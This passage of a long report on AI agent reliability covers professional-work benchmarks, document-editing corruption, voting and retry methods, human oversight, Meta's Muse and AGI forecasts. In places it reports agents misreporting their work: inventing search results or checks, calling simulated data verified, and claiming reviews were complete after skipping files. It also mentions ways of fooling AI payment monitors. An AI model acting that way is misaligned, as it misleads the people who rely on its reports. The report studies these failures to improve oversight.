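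The RLI also leaves out work that requires talking to the client, working in a team or waiting months for a result. The researchers made sure that each brief and its files contained enough information to finish the job. The furniture wholesaler would rarely give her agent such complete information. If she wanted pictures of a new chair for her catalogue, she might forget to mention that the customer had already rejected the dark fabric.

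### Why GDPval scores are higher

In autumn 2025, GPT-5 passed 1.7% of the RLI projects. On GDPval, OpenAI's test of professional tasks, GPT-5's work beat a professional's 39.0% of the time.

Patwardhan and colleagues chose GDPval's occupations from the nine sectors that contribute most to the US economy. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience supplied tasks based on their own work. GDPval's graders work blind, but the RLI's judges know which version is the professional's because they use it as the reference, and this might make them harder on the agent.

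The most likely cause of the gap is the kind of work tested, since neither stricter grading nor longer projects seems to explain it. The 39.0% counts only outright wins, while the RLI also accepts work that is as good as the professional's. The RLI's projects took people 29 hours on average, compared with about 7 for GDPval's published tasks, but longer RLI projects weren't harder for agents than shorter ones. Mazeika and colleagues describe GDPval's tasks as ones that many professions share, such as writing, searching the web and administration. A language model can produce a memo directly and reread it for mistakes, but it has to play an animation to check it.

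GDPval's newest scores can't be compared with GPT-5's 39.0% because OpenAI now uses an internal successor, GDPval v2, with longer projects in consulting, finance and design. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 6.2 percentage points higher on GDPval v2 than GPT-6 Astra while writing 22% fewer tokens. *Claude Opus 5 is a workhorse* reports that Claude Opus 5 reached an Elo rating of 1861 on a separate version run by the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis. Elo ratings come from comparing models with one another, and a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning a comparison. Both results show that models are improving, but not how often their work is as good as a professional's.

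Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, object to GDPval choosing fields by their share of the economy, because many tasks don't justify the price of a leading model. Their own benchmark has 206 tasks in 11 fields where they expect frontier models to matter most, including chip design, law and quantitative trading. It deliberately omits government and real estate. This selection makes sense for tracking the most advanced uses of AI, but GDPval's breadth is an advantage for judging a general-purpose agent, because people would also use such an agent for work like property paperwork.

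### Getting the whole job right

Unlike GDPval, some tests list what the work must contain and fail an agent that leaves anything out. According to *Apodex 1.1* (2026), a report on a competing model, GDPval emphasises the quality of the product, while APEX-Agents emphasises working through many files and applications until the job meets strict criteria.

For the *APEX-Agents* benchmark (Vidgen, Mann and colleagues, 2026), investment banking analysts, management consultants and corporate lawyers wrote 480 tasks set in 33 simulated workplaces full of files. An agent might have to review a contract, value a company in a spreadsheet or reconcile survey results. *Is Bash All You Need?* (2026), which reuses the benchmark, scores each run by the share of criteria it meets, but counts it as a pass only if it meets all of them.

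| Test | Work | To pass | Best pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| APEX-Agents (January 2026) | Banking, consulting, law | Meet every criterion | 24.0% |
| AA-Briefcase (June 2026) | Office projects lasting weeks | Meet every criterion | 3% |
| DAYJOB: Tax | Professional tax assignments | Reach 95% on the criteria | 10.8% |

The APEX-Agents figure is for Gemini 3 Flash, now several generations old. The other two figures are harder to attribute to old models. AA-Briefcase gives agents thousands of fragments, such as chat threads, emails and meeting transcripts. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* reports that Claude Fable 5 met the most criteria in June but completed only 3% of the tasks in full. Weaker models missed important files or produced unusable work. Stronger ones did what the request explicitly asked for but missed details they could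 find only by combining several sources, and a busy manager would probably miss those details too.

The tax test has 50 assignments and 1,789 files, and agents have to notice problems the client may have overlooked. Claude Sonnet 5.5 ranked first on Surge AI's *DAYJOB* with 10.8%, ahead of the larger Fable 5.1 (9.6%) and Opus 5.5 (9.2%). GPT-6 Astra passed 4.8%.

Partial credit gives a much rosier picture. Anthropic lists these November scores.

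| | Claude Fable 5.2 | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra | Gemini 4 Carbon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remote Labor Index | 41.3% | 21.3% | 20.8% | not given |
| AutomationBench (business workflows) | 51.4% | 42.5% | 41.4% | 53.9% |
| AA-Briefcase v1.1 (score on the criteria) | 66.1% | 61.2% | 52.0% | 61.8% |

Fable 5.2 gets about two-thirds of the marks on AA-Briefcase, but it could do so while completing few of the tasks. If a task had 20 criteria and an agent met each one 90% of the time, independently, it would meet all 20 only about 12% of the time.

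The best model also depends on the work. Fable 5.2 is far ahead on the RLI, while Gemini 4 Carbon leads on AutomationBench. On AA-Briefcase, Opus 5.5 has a slightly higher Elo rating than Fable 5.2 (1800 to 1785), even though it meets fewer criteria. thezvi's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* reports that Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, called Fable 5.2 "jagged AGI". It also says that Fable 5.2 won't be appreciably better than Opus 5.5 for most household purposes.

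Results on Agents' Last Exam, another test of multi-step professional tasks, match the RLI's least closely. In June, GPT-5.5 had the highest pass rate, 24.0%, and most agents passed nothing on the hardest of the test's three levels, according to The Executive Brief's *GPT-5.5 tops Agents' Last Exam with 24.0%*. In November, OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.2 points above GPT-6 Astra on the partial-credit measure and 5.5 points above Fable 5.2, at about a twentieth of Fable 5.2's cost. GPT-6 Astra was therefore about 0.3 points ahead of Fable 5.2, although Fable 5.2 passes twice as many RLI projects. The comparison is slightly uneven because Fable 5.2's score covers only 113 of the 122 tasks. Even so, a company choosing an agent for spreadsheets and memos has little reason to rely on the RLI ranking, which is based partly on animation.

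Two of the November results bear directly on reliability. AA-AnalystAgent tests whether agents can get figures from real spreadsheets and reports, such as how much California's Medicaid programme spent on medical transport. GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5% of the questions correctly on all five attempts, so an analyst who needed the same kind of figure every month could depend on it for about that share of questions. In Harvey LAB-AA, a legal test, one invented citation or other material factual error reduces the score for the whole submission to zero. IBTimes UK reports OpenAI's claim that Astra passed at more than twice Fable 5.2's rate. Without the pass rate itself, a law firm can't tell how many submissions it would still have to correct.

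### Twenty edits to the same document

A lot of office work consists of changing a document that already exists. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026), a Microsoft study, tested how well models preserve a document's content when they edit it. The best models of last spring corrupted a quarter of the content. The study measured the damage without an answer key by pairing every instruction with another that reverses it.

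The benchmark DELEGATE-52 has models edit real documents and then reverse the edits. The documents come from 52 fields, including recipes, subtitles, crystallography and textile patterns. One is the accounting ledger of a nonprofit called Hack Club. The model first splits it into separate files by type of expense. In a new session, it merges the files back into one ledger in date order. If the model did both jobs perfectly, the result would match the original. Ten such round trips make 20 edits.

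For each field, a program compares the contents of the final document with the original. In a recipe, the ingredients and the steps each count for 40% of the score and the tips for 20%. The model loses a lot of marks if it changes 200 grams of butter to 800, but none if it writes the amount as 0.2 kilograms.

| Model | Score after 2 edits | After 10 | After 20 | Runs with a sudden large loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
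| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8% | 86.6% | 80.9% | 38.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2% | 79.5% | 73.1% | 49.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3% | 79.4% | 71.5% | 55.2% |
| GPT-4o | 45.6% | 18.8% | 14.7% | 96.4% |

Average scores fell smoothly, but about 80% of the total damage came from sudden large losses in individual documents, which Laban and colleagues defined as drops of at least 10 points in a single round trip. Gemini 3.1 Pro had no such losses in 62% of its runs. Better models had them later and less often than weaker models, but made about as many small errors.

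Gemini 3.1 Pro scored at least 98%, the threshold for counting as ready, in 11 of the 52 fields. If damage built up evenly across edits, reaching 98% would require preserving 99.9% of the content at each edit. Gemini preserved about 99%, so it would have to lose about a tenth as much per edit.

Models did more damage to larger documents. After 20 edits, GPT-5.4 scored 91% on a document of 1,000 tokens and 60% on one of 10,000. All four models tested with tools for reading files, writing files and running code did worse than they did without them, although the harness was basic. Weak models did most of their damage by deleting content, while the best models mostly kept the content but made it incorrect. The wholesaler would probably notice if forty chairs were missing from her price list, but probably not if they had the wrong prices.

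The experiment is harsher than most office work in some ways. Many of its edits restructure an entire document, which the models found harder than small local changes. Nobody reviews the document between edits, and the model can't check its work against the original. But 20 edits aren't many for a price list that changes every week. When the researchers continued to 100 edits, the damage kept accumulating, though more slowly.

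The paper came out in April 2026, before any of today's leading models. GPT-5.4 scored 71.5%, up from 14.7% for the version of GPT-4o in the table, which appeared 16 months earlier. At that pace, the 25% figure is probably out of date for the best models, though the 98% bar is far above where they were in the spring.

### Why is software different?

Python was the one field in DELEGATE-52 where most models were ready, and programming is also where people use agents most. *Agents on Rails* (Kryukov and Petrov, September 2026) tested Claude Fable 5.1 on 21 real tasks in Ruby on Rails, a popular framework for building websites. It succeeded in 58 of 63 runs at an average cost of $1.19, and half the runs took less than five and a half minutes. It solved 20 of the tasks at least once and, assuming three runs per task, must have solved 18 or 19 every time.

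The same model did much worse elsewhere.

| Test of Claude Fable 5.1 | Score |
|---|---|
| Ruby on Rails tasks | 92% |
| FrontierCode 2.0 (harder programming) | 32.4% |
| AutomationBench (business workflows) | 31.4% |
| Remote Labor Index | 17.9% |
| DAYJOB: Tax | 9.6% |

The second row is a reason not to make too much of the contrast. Designers can make software tests as hard as they like, and an agent that does routine website work almost perfectly can still fail two-thirds of a harder set. Mercor's *Claude Fable 5 tops APEX-SWE with a 20-point lead* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 solved 65.5% of the tasks in June on APEX-SWE, which is from the makers of APEX-Agents. Kan and colleagues found GPT-6.2 Astra weak at software engineering even though it came first on GDPx overall. Still, no result in tax or architecture comes close to the Rails result.

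One explanation is that software can be tested automatically, so an agent that has broken something can run the tests, read the error and try again before anyone sees the work. Results from the RLI support this. Mazeika and colleagues traced many failures to agents' inability to check their own work, particularly in architecture, games and websites, where somebody has to look at the result and interact with it. Games and websites are software too, but an automatic test wouldn't have caught the problem with the agents' games, which ran but had graphics that weren't good enough to sell.

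But tests available on the job can't explain the Python result, because the models in the main DELEGATE-52 experiment had no tools and couldn't run anything. Seventeen of the 19 still met the threshold, so they must have acquired the skill in training. They may have read an enormous amount of code, or the reason may be that developers can train a model on programming tasks by rewarding it whenever the tests pass, which is harder to do for fiction. Laban and colleagues lean towards the second explanation, but their data can't separate the two. The models also did relatively well with chess records and molecules, which are repetitive and highly structured, so some of Python's advantage may come from its structure.

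Easy undo is a good explanation of why programmers use agents so much, but it doesn't explain well why agents score so highly, because no benchmark gives credit for reversible mistakes. A developer can usually undo a bad change in a few minutes by restoring the previous version, whereas an accountant who files a wrong return has a much bigger problem. An agent that is right nine times in ten is therefore already useful to a developer.

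If automatic checking is the main cause, agents should improve fastest in other fields where a program can check the work. Bookkeeping looks promising because the accounts have to balance. Tax is less promising than it seems, because a program can confirm that the figures in a return add up but can't easily detect that the client forgot to mention a rental property.

### In actual workplaces

Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, has tested agents on its own staff's work. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave agents jobs such as graphic design and planning research projects, and graded the results by the standards they apply to colleagues. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra had the highest scores in October, with an average of 65% of the marks. When one of Epoch's researchers had earlier tried to automate his own job, AI failed every task.

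*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), a follow-up covering six models, reports that none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. Epoch is a small organisation with unusual work, so the result may not carry over to an insurance office. But it is consistent with the difference between the RLI, where the client's brief contains everything the agent needs, and a workplace, where the agent has to gather the context itself. OpenAI's figures for its own researchers' work point the same way.

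OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November study with Upwork, found that demand for freelance services is shifting as AI use grows, and that clients now ask for AI in more kinds of work. AI-related projects had larger budgets and took more hours. Clients may be hiring people to use AI on more ambitious projects, as one would expect while agents still fail most projects on their own. But the study counts only the jobs that clients post, so it misses work they give to agents instead, such as designing a logo.

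## What can make an agent more reliable without a better model?

The furniture wholesaler can't retrain the model behind her agent, but she can change how she uses it. She can run a job several times, split it into smaller steps, keep backups, limit what the agent may do, approve its actions, or have a person take over. These methods address different kinds of failure, and some of them don't help with a mistake the agent makes every time.

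### Trying again

Retrying needs a checker, a person or program that decides whether to accept a result. With a perfect checker, the success rate over k attempts is pass@k, the chance that at least one attempt succeeds. Retrying can therefore add at most the difference between pass@k and the single-run success rate. A real checker does worse, because it rejects some good results or accepts some bad ones. For GPT-6 Astra on ShellBench, three attempts could add at most 12.6 percentage points, because Astra failed a quarter of the tasks every time.

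This limit applies to fresh attempts with the same instructions. If the checker also reports what went wrong, the agent can use that information in its next attempt and may succeed at a task it would otherwise always fail.

Suppose an agent succeeds 80% of the time, and the checker accepts every good result but also one bad result in ten. Each attempt has an 80% chance of producing a good result that is accepted and a 2% chance of producing a bad one that is accepted. This means 2.4% of the accepted results will be wrong, however many times the agent retries. On a harder task, where the agent succeeds only 20% of the time, the same checker would accept 8 bad results for every 20 good ones, so 29% of the accepted results would be wrong.

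Retries can also repeat an action that already worked. If a bank's confirmation of a payment gets lost, the agent doesn't know whether the payment went through. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) cites two benchmarks that measure this problem. In UndoBench, simply retrying after a lost confirmation duplicated the action in 53% of trials. In LIMBO, leading models duplicated a pending or redelivered request in 56% to 74% of episodes. The usual remedy is an idempotency key, a label that lets the receiving service recognise a repeated request and ignore it. Putting a key on every request cut LIMBO's duplicate rate from 28% to 4%. But a model writes each request afresh, so a key based on the request's wording may be different on the retry.

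### Voting among runs

Voting can make a step more reliable without a checker. The harness runs the step three times and keeps the answer that at least two runs agree on. If each run is right 90% of the time and mistakes are independent, all three are right 72.9% of the time and exactly two are right 24.3% of the time, so the majority is right 97.2% of the time. This takes three times the compute. Over ten such steps, the chance of getting everything right rises from 35% to 75%.

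The gain shrinks if the runs make the same mistakes. In the third row of this table, all three runs make the same mistake on 5% of steps, and their other mistakes are independent.

| | One step | Ten steps |
|---|---|---|
| One run | 90% | 35% |
| Majority of three, independent mistakes | 97.2% | 75% |
| Majority of three, half the mistakes shared | 94.2% | 55% |
| Majority of three, all mistakes shared | 90% | 35% |

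Adding more runs barely helps in the third case. Even with unlimited votes, the chance of getting ten steps right would only reach 60%.

Copies of one model share mistakes partly because they read the same evidence. A hundred runs of the wholesaler's agent would all send the final notice to the customer with the phone promise, because none would have evidence of the call. Wang and colleagues cite a study by Luca Zanolini of AI monitors that approve payments, in which every reliable way of fooling the monitors exploited a source of evidence they shared. A rule that counted independent sources instead of votes blocked 0.9% of correct payments, while the best equally safe voting rule blocked 7.4%.

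Voting can also make a weak agent worse. If each run is right 40% of the time, at least two of three runs are right only 35% of the time. Voting works only if the harness can detect when two answers agree, which is easy for payment amounts but hard for letters.

### A million steps without an error

Voting is much more effective when a task is split into small steps. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) demonstrated this on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves.

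Each call to the model made a single move. The prompt contained the rules, a strategy, the previous move and the current position, and the model replied with the next move and the resulting position. The harness collected replies until one answer was three votes ahead of any other, then passed the new position to the next call. No prompt included the long history of earlier moves, so old mistakes couldn't cause new ones in the way Sinha and colleagues observed. The system made every move correctly using GPT-4.1 mini, a small model that doesn't reason before answering.

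If a model gets a step right with probability p, and all its wrong votes go to the same alternative, an answer that needs a lead of k votes is right with this probability:

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

Raising this to the power of the number of steps gives the chance of finishing the whole task. The results below are for the 20-disk puzzle and a model that is right 99.9% of the time.

| Lead required | Chance of a perfect solution |
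|---|---|
| 1 vote | almost 0 |
| 2 votes | 35% |
| 3 votes | 99.9% |

The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so a much longer task needs few extra votes. By the same formula, even a model that is wrong one time in ten could probably finish the puzzle with a lead of eight.

Splitting the task into single moves keeps the cost down. Under Meyerson and colleagues' cost formula, if a model gets 99% of moves right, assigning 100 moves to each call instead of one would roughly double the cost of a million-step task. Assigning 1,000 would multiply it by about 17,000, because hardly any reply would be free of mistakes and the votes would almost never match.

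The calculation also depends on mistakes being independent. When the researchers ran the model twice on 10,000 sample moves, it never got the same move wrong both times. But in the full run a few moves were unusually hard, and one took 18 rounds of voting. The system discarded replies that were too long or in the wrong format, since these often came from muddled reasoning. Replies longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for shorter ones. Discarding suspect replies mainly reduced the number of moves on which the first two votes were both wrong.

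The puzzle suited this method unusually well. Each call needs only the current position of the disks, and the researchers' strategy determines every move. The moves are all alike, a program can compare the answers exactly, and a losing vote has no effect. A short conventional program could also solve the puzzle, but Meyerson and colleagues accept this because they wanted to test a model's ability to follow a plan for a million steps, rather than to devise one.

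The wholesaler's invoices lack most of these advantages. Voting could catch a misread amount, but it may not help an agent decide whether to believe a customer, which can depend on something that isn't in the prompt. Meyerson and colleagues say it is not yet known which important tasks are hard to split this way. In preliminary experiments, their agents chose how to split a problem themselves and had promising results on multiplying large numbers, though that task also has exact answers.

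### Where errors enter

Most agents don't work in such tiny steps, so it helps to know where their mistakes begin. In a November 2026 study, Wang and colleagues examined 95 failed runs by six multi-agent systems, in which several agents share a task. Most of the tasks were research questions, including GAIA's. A separate instance of Claude read each run in full and identified the earliest mistake that led to the failure, how it spread, and which safeguards could have caught it.

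The first mistake typically came 18% of the way through a run, and its effect on the result appeared much later. In 42% of runs, this mistake was a wrong decision despite adequate information, and in 26% the agent had made something up, such as a search result or a check it never performed.

In 68 of the 95 runs, the record contained evidence of the mistake before the run failed, but agents acted on that evidence in only seven. In 41 runs no agent mentioned the evidence, and in 19 an agent acknowledged it and carried on. For example, one agent noted that some distances were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified. Agents or tools flagged a problem in 29 runs, but no response completely removed the mistake. Typically, the agent changed its next action but kept the false belief behind the mistake, and soon got stuck again.

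| Safeguard | Failed runs it could have reached |
|---|---|
| Independent judge that reads the unused evidence | 74% |
| Goals and limits fixed in writing at the start | 67% |
| Checking beliefs against the actual files or pages | 43% |
| Rule for stopping when progress stalls | 40% |
| Recording a source for every stored fact | 38% |
| Human review | 33% |
| Rules that block forbidden actions | 32% |
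| Automatic tests | 21% |

These percentages are Claude's judgments, and nobody reran the tasks with the safeguards in place. The study covers only failures, so it can't show how often an independent judge would interrupt a run that was going well. No person checked the labels directly, but in 88 of the runs, earlier researchers had marked the decisive mistake by hand, and Claude's choice was within one step of theirs 59% of the time. The two don't have to match, because Claude was looking for the earliest mistake. The runs come from data sets published in 2025, and newer agents may fail differently.

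One result doesn't depend on Claude. A text search showed that a content filter at the model's provider had crashed 26 of the 58 runs by a system called Magentic-One. In 25 of them, the harness then printed a final answer that no agent had written. Developers could fix that fault without any voting or judging.

Wang and colleagues also use a simple model to show how much correcting mistakes matters. Suppose an agent that is on track makes a mistake in 3% of steps, and an uncorrected mistake has a 5% chance per step of ruining the run. If the agent never corrects its mistakes, about 11% of runs survive 100 steps. If it has a 25% chance per step of correcting a mistake, about 64% survive. Halving the rate of new mistakes instead would raise survival only to 31%.

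### Saving and undoing

A harness can save the agent's state at intervals and return to an earlier point when something goes wrong. Wang and colleagues judged that going back would have been enough in 35 of the 95 runs. In another 56, the fault was in the plan, the instructions or the rule for stopping, so the restored agent would probably have repeated it. Somebody still has to notice the problem and choose the right point to return to.

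Restoring an agent to an earlier state doesn't undo the changes it has made elsewhere. In a test that simulated a software company, an agent had to ask a colleague called Alex Turner where to find some code. The agent renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and spent the remaining 81 turns waiting for a reply. Restoring it would have let it try again, but its account would still have had the wrong name.

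An agent restored from a saved state can also repeat actions it has already taken. Researchers have shown that agents can make the same payment twice after a restore, because the saved state predates the first payment. The harness therefore needs a separate record of payments made and messages sent.

Delaying some actions is safer than trying to undo them. The harness can hold letters and payments in an outbox until someone has checked them. If the wholesaler's agent writes its letters in the morning and the harness sends them at five o'clock, she has several hours to remember the phone promise. But a delay doesn't work for phone calls, or for any task where the agent needs a reply before it can continue.

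### Restricting permissions

Permissions limit the damage an agent can do, but they don't make it better at the task. A rule against changing user accounts would have stopped the agent from renaming itself Alex Turner, but the agent still wouldn't have known whom to ask. In Wang and colleagues' study, such rules were the most direct remedy in only three runs. This count probably understates their value for personal agents, because almost none of the runs interacted with an outside system.

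A rule that lets the agent send payment reminders doesn't determine whether a particular customer should get one. Strict rules also prevent some useful work. A defence against prompt injection called CaMeL separates the user's instructions from untrusted data, so that the agent can't take new instructions from text on a web page. It therefore works poorly on tasks where the next step depends on what the page contains.

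### Do people review what they approve?

Asking a person for approval can stop a bad action before it happens, provided that the person reviews the request. If each check takes the wholesaler 12 minutes, approving fifty jobs a day would take her ten hours. Tomašev and colleagues borrow the management term "span of control", the number of workers one manager can supervise effectively. They argue that developers need to find out how many agents an expert can oversee without too much fatigue or too many errors.

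Limited evidence suggests that people do not review agents' work reliably. Wang and colleagues summarise a controlled study by Dissanayake and colleagues in which 36 people supervised a coding agent. The participants were confident in their reviews but missed defects that caused no visible error, because they ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence about the particular change. Unreviewed merges have also risen at organisations that use a lot of AI. Neither finding shows how often people read a personal agent's request before approving it.

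Approval is also weaker when the reviewer relies on the agent's own account of its work. Wang and colleagues cite tests in which coding agents skipped files they were supposed to review in 68% of runs. In 80% of those runs, the agent either said its review was complete or didn't mention the skipped files. A reviewer who trusted the agents' reports would have been misled in more than half of all runs.

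An approval request should therefore show the evidence, such as the supplier's invoice beside the proposed payment. It also helps to ask for approval less often. If only five of the wholesaler's fifty daily jobs are payments, and she approves only those, careful checking takes one hour instead of ten. Interfaces that make people stop and think can also reduce overreliance on AI, as experiments by Buçinca and colleagues (2021) found.

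### Handing over to a person

An agent could ask for help only when its confidence is low. Suppose it would get 90 of 100 jobs right on its own, and it passes 20 of them to a person who is right 98% of the time.

| How well the agent picks the 20 jobs | Jobs done correctly |
|---|---|
| All 10 likely failures are among them | 99.6% |
| Half of the failures are among them | 94.6% |
| It picks at random | 91.6% |

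The person does the same amount of work in each case, so the benefit depends on how well the agent's confidence separates its failures from its successes. Current agents are often poor at this. They also have to notice that something is wrong. In tests with faulty tools, agents flagged 91% of explicit errors but only 59% of plausible wrong values.

Agents with nearly the same accuracy can need quite different amounts of human review. In a comparison using READY, a method for choosing when a person should review an agent's work, two systems' accuracy without help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach a reliability target of 76%, one needed human review of 29.6% of its work and the other needed 39.2%.

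Companies that use agents already rely heavily on human intervention. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2026) studied 86 working systems and found that 68% ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened.

### Muse's human callers

On September 16, 2026, Meta announced that it was expanding a test in which Muse phoned American businesses for users. Koebler (2026) reported in *Meta Tests Muse AI Agent Calls That Are Actually Made By Humans* that Meta was also testing a version among its staff that let Muse pass a request to a human caller. Meta had switched this on for half of its employees, according to *Meta testing a ‘human concierge’ for its new personal AI agent, Muse* in The Business Times.

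A Meta vice-president told employees that in some tests, having people make the calls could raise the success rate to 95–98%. She said the rate for AI calls was lower but gave no number. The 95–98% therefore measures how well people make phone calls, not how often Muse succeeds alone or how well it chooses which calls to hand over.

Some of the failures had little to do with the model's ability. One employee said an insurance company kept hanging up when it heard the caller was an AI. A more capable model would have the same trouble unless it pretended to be human, but having a person make the call can fix the problem.

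Using human callers also caused problems. Koebler reports that one tester learned only after the call that a person had made it, and worried about the information they had shared. According to The Business Times, another employee found a racist reference by the human caller in a call transcript. The vice-president admitted that Meta should have told people about the human callers first, and the company withdrew the feature, saying it would release human calling only with "the proper disclosures". *Meta's Muse can now make calls on your behalf* (Bell, 2026) reports that Meta opened Muse's phone calls to paying subscribers in November.

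Other companies have done much the same. Facebook tested an assistant called M a decade ago, and people did about 70% of its work, by later media estimates. Google's Duplex phoned restaurants and other businesses. Shivam's *Why human oversight remains crucial as AI agents become more autonomous* reports that in 2019 about a quarter of Duplex's calls began with a human caller, and 15% of the rest needed a person to step in. People therefore took part in about 36% of all calls.

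For someone who only wants a haircut appointment, a service is reliable if 95% of its calls succeed, whoever makes them, and there is nothing wrong with openly passing difficult calls to a person. But a service that relies on those people isn't a reliable agent in the sense of a system that does the work without human attention, because a contractor's time counts as much as the user's.

The difference also affects cost and privacy. If 10 million users each wanted one ten-minute call a month, and human callers handled the same share as they did for Duplex, the company would need nearly 4,000 of them working full-time. A user might be willing to tell an AI, but not a stranger in a call centre, about a medical appointment. Meta has not published how often its agent succeeds without human help, which users would need to know to judge the agent itself.

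## When do forecasters expect such an agent?

Published dates for human-level AI range from the end of this year to the 2040s, and hardly any forecasters say how often the system would have to succeed. Most predict something slightly different from a general-purpose digital agent: personal assistants, AI employees, automated programmers, or artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means a system that matches people at most intellectual work. These are the best-known forecasts about agents.

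| Forecaster | Made in | Wording | Due |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bill Gates | November 2023 | "In the next five years, this will change completely" | November 2028 |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner | June 2024 | AGI by 2027 is "strikingly plausible" | End of 2027 |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive | January 2025 | "in 2025, we may see the first AI agents 'join the workforce'" | End of 2025 |
| Anthropic | March 2025 | "powerful AI systems will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027" | Early 2027 |
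| *AI 2027*, a scenario | April 2025 | Agents are "in practice unreliable" in 2025, but AI then takes over coding | Mid-2025 and early 2027 |
| Andrej Karpathy, a former head of self-driving at Tesla | October 2025 | "It's the decade of agents" | About 2035 |

### Forecasts that have come due

Altman also expected agents to "materially change the output of companies", according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI begins 2025 with massive hype for AGI superintelligence* (2025). In *Why Didn't AI "Join the Workforce" in 2025?*, Newport recalls that OpenAI's chief product officer said agents would do tasks that year such as filling out paperwork and booking hotel rooms.

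Altman was largely right about programming. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had annualized revenue of more than $500 million by September 2025 and more than $2.5 billion by February 2026. Outside programming, his forecast mostly failed. In October 2025, the best agent could do only 2.5% of the Remote Labor Index's freelance projects. Goldman (2025), in *From OpenAI to Nvidia researchers agree AI agents have a long way*, reported that researchers at a Berkeley event in August 2025 pointed to "narrow wins" in fields such as coding. Marcus was harsher in *AI Agents have, so far, mostly been a dud*. It seems fair to call the forecast half right, though Altman's "may" makes it hard to call false.

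Lifland, Larsen and colleagues did better in *AI 2027*. In their account of mid-2025, titled "Stumbling Agents", they expected companies to advertise agents as personal assistants that could order a burrito, but few people to use them. The AI Futures Project graded its own scenario in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) and judged this part broadly accurate. The customer complaints of 2025 support that judgment.

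The numbers in *AI 2027* were less accurate. It predicted that agents would score 65% on OSWorld, the test of simple desktop tasks, by mid-2025. *Agents lag behind AI 2027's schedule* (2025) pointed out that they were behind, but they caught up within months. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* gives a final score for the year of 72.6%, well above the 60% that the median forecaster in a separate survey had expected. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software faults, both forecasts were too high. *AI 2027* predicted 85% by mid-2025, when the best score was 74.5%, and the survey predicted 88% by the end of the year, when it was 80.9%.

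### Forecasts still open

Gates predicted that people would stop switching between apps and instead tell a device what they wanted, as Cyber Daily's *Bill Gates shares thoughts on AI-powered ‘agents’* (2023) reports. Fortune (2023) quotes him predicting that "anyone who’s online" would be able to have an AI assistant "in the near future". Muse and Dots already take requests this way. The forecast has almost two years left and will probably come true in the sense that such assistants will be widely available. It is less certain that people will be able to stop using apps themselves, and Gates never said how often the assistant had to get things right.

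Aschenbrenner's forecast has 13 months left to come true. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) interprets it as predicting models that can do the work of an AI researcher or engineer. The scorecard graded it "open" in the middle of this year, and it is still open. OpenAI's agents still fail most research tasks that take people 4 to 8 hours, and none of the models Epoch AI tested on its own work met the standard for an employee.

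Anthropic's forecast, which Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* examines, is due within months. It requires AI to match Nobel Prize winners, and progress in mathematics has been good. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) counted more than a dozen open questions that AI agents had settled by August, with computer-checked proofs. But Anthropic based the forecast on Amodei's description, which also includes doing anything a person can do when working virtually. The best agent still fails most freelance projects, so AI will probably not meet that requirement on time.

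Karpathy's standard was an agent that one would hire as an employee or intern. In Patel's podcast interview, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, he said that agents lacked intelligence, couldn't use computers properly and didn't remember what people told them. His ten-year estimate came from intuition, after about 15 years of watching other people's predictions fail. Willison (2025), in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, had accepted 2025 as the year of agents only the day before, and attributed the disagreement to different definitions of "agent". Some of Karpathy's reasons have weakened since then. On OSWorld 2.0, the share of long screen-based tasks that the best agent fully completes has roughly doubled since June.

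Two smaller forecasts concern tasks closer to everyday delegation. In January 2026, *Hurtling through 2026* gave AI about an 80% chance of being able to organise a child's birthday party for 20 guests by the end of the year, and about a 20% chance for a typical wedding with 100 guests. By August it was unclear whether AI could organise the party, because the necessary skills seemed to exist but nobody had shown an agent doing the whole job. The wedding was still far off, and the forecaster expected poor reliability and judgment to be the main obstacles. The same forecaster had badly underestimated progress in mathematics, so AI's skill at hard problems had advanced faster than its skill at running an event.

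### Surveys, platforms and models

The scorecard also collects forecasts for AGI.

| Source | Forecast |
|---|---|
| Elon Musk | By the end of 2026 |
| Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind | About 50% by 2030 |
| Samotsvety, a group of forecasters | About 28% by 2030 |
| Metaculus, a forecasting platform | 25% by 2029, 50% by 2033 |
| Survey of 2,778 AI researchers | 50% by 2040 |

The definitions differ a lot. Metaculus's best-known AGI question also requires the system to assemble a model car, so if the figures refer to that question, a purely digital agent could arrive sooner. The date given for the researchers looks too early, because their 2023 survey put a 50% chance on machines doing every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. The researchers also answered before any of today's agents existed.

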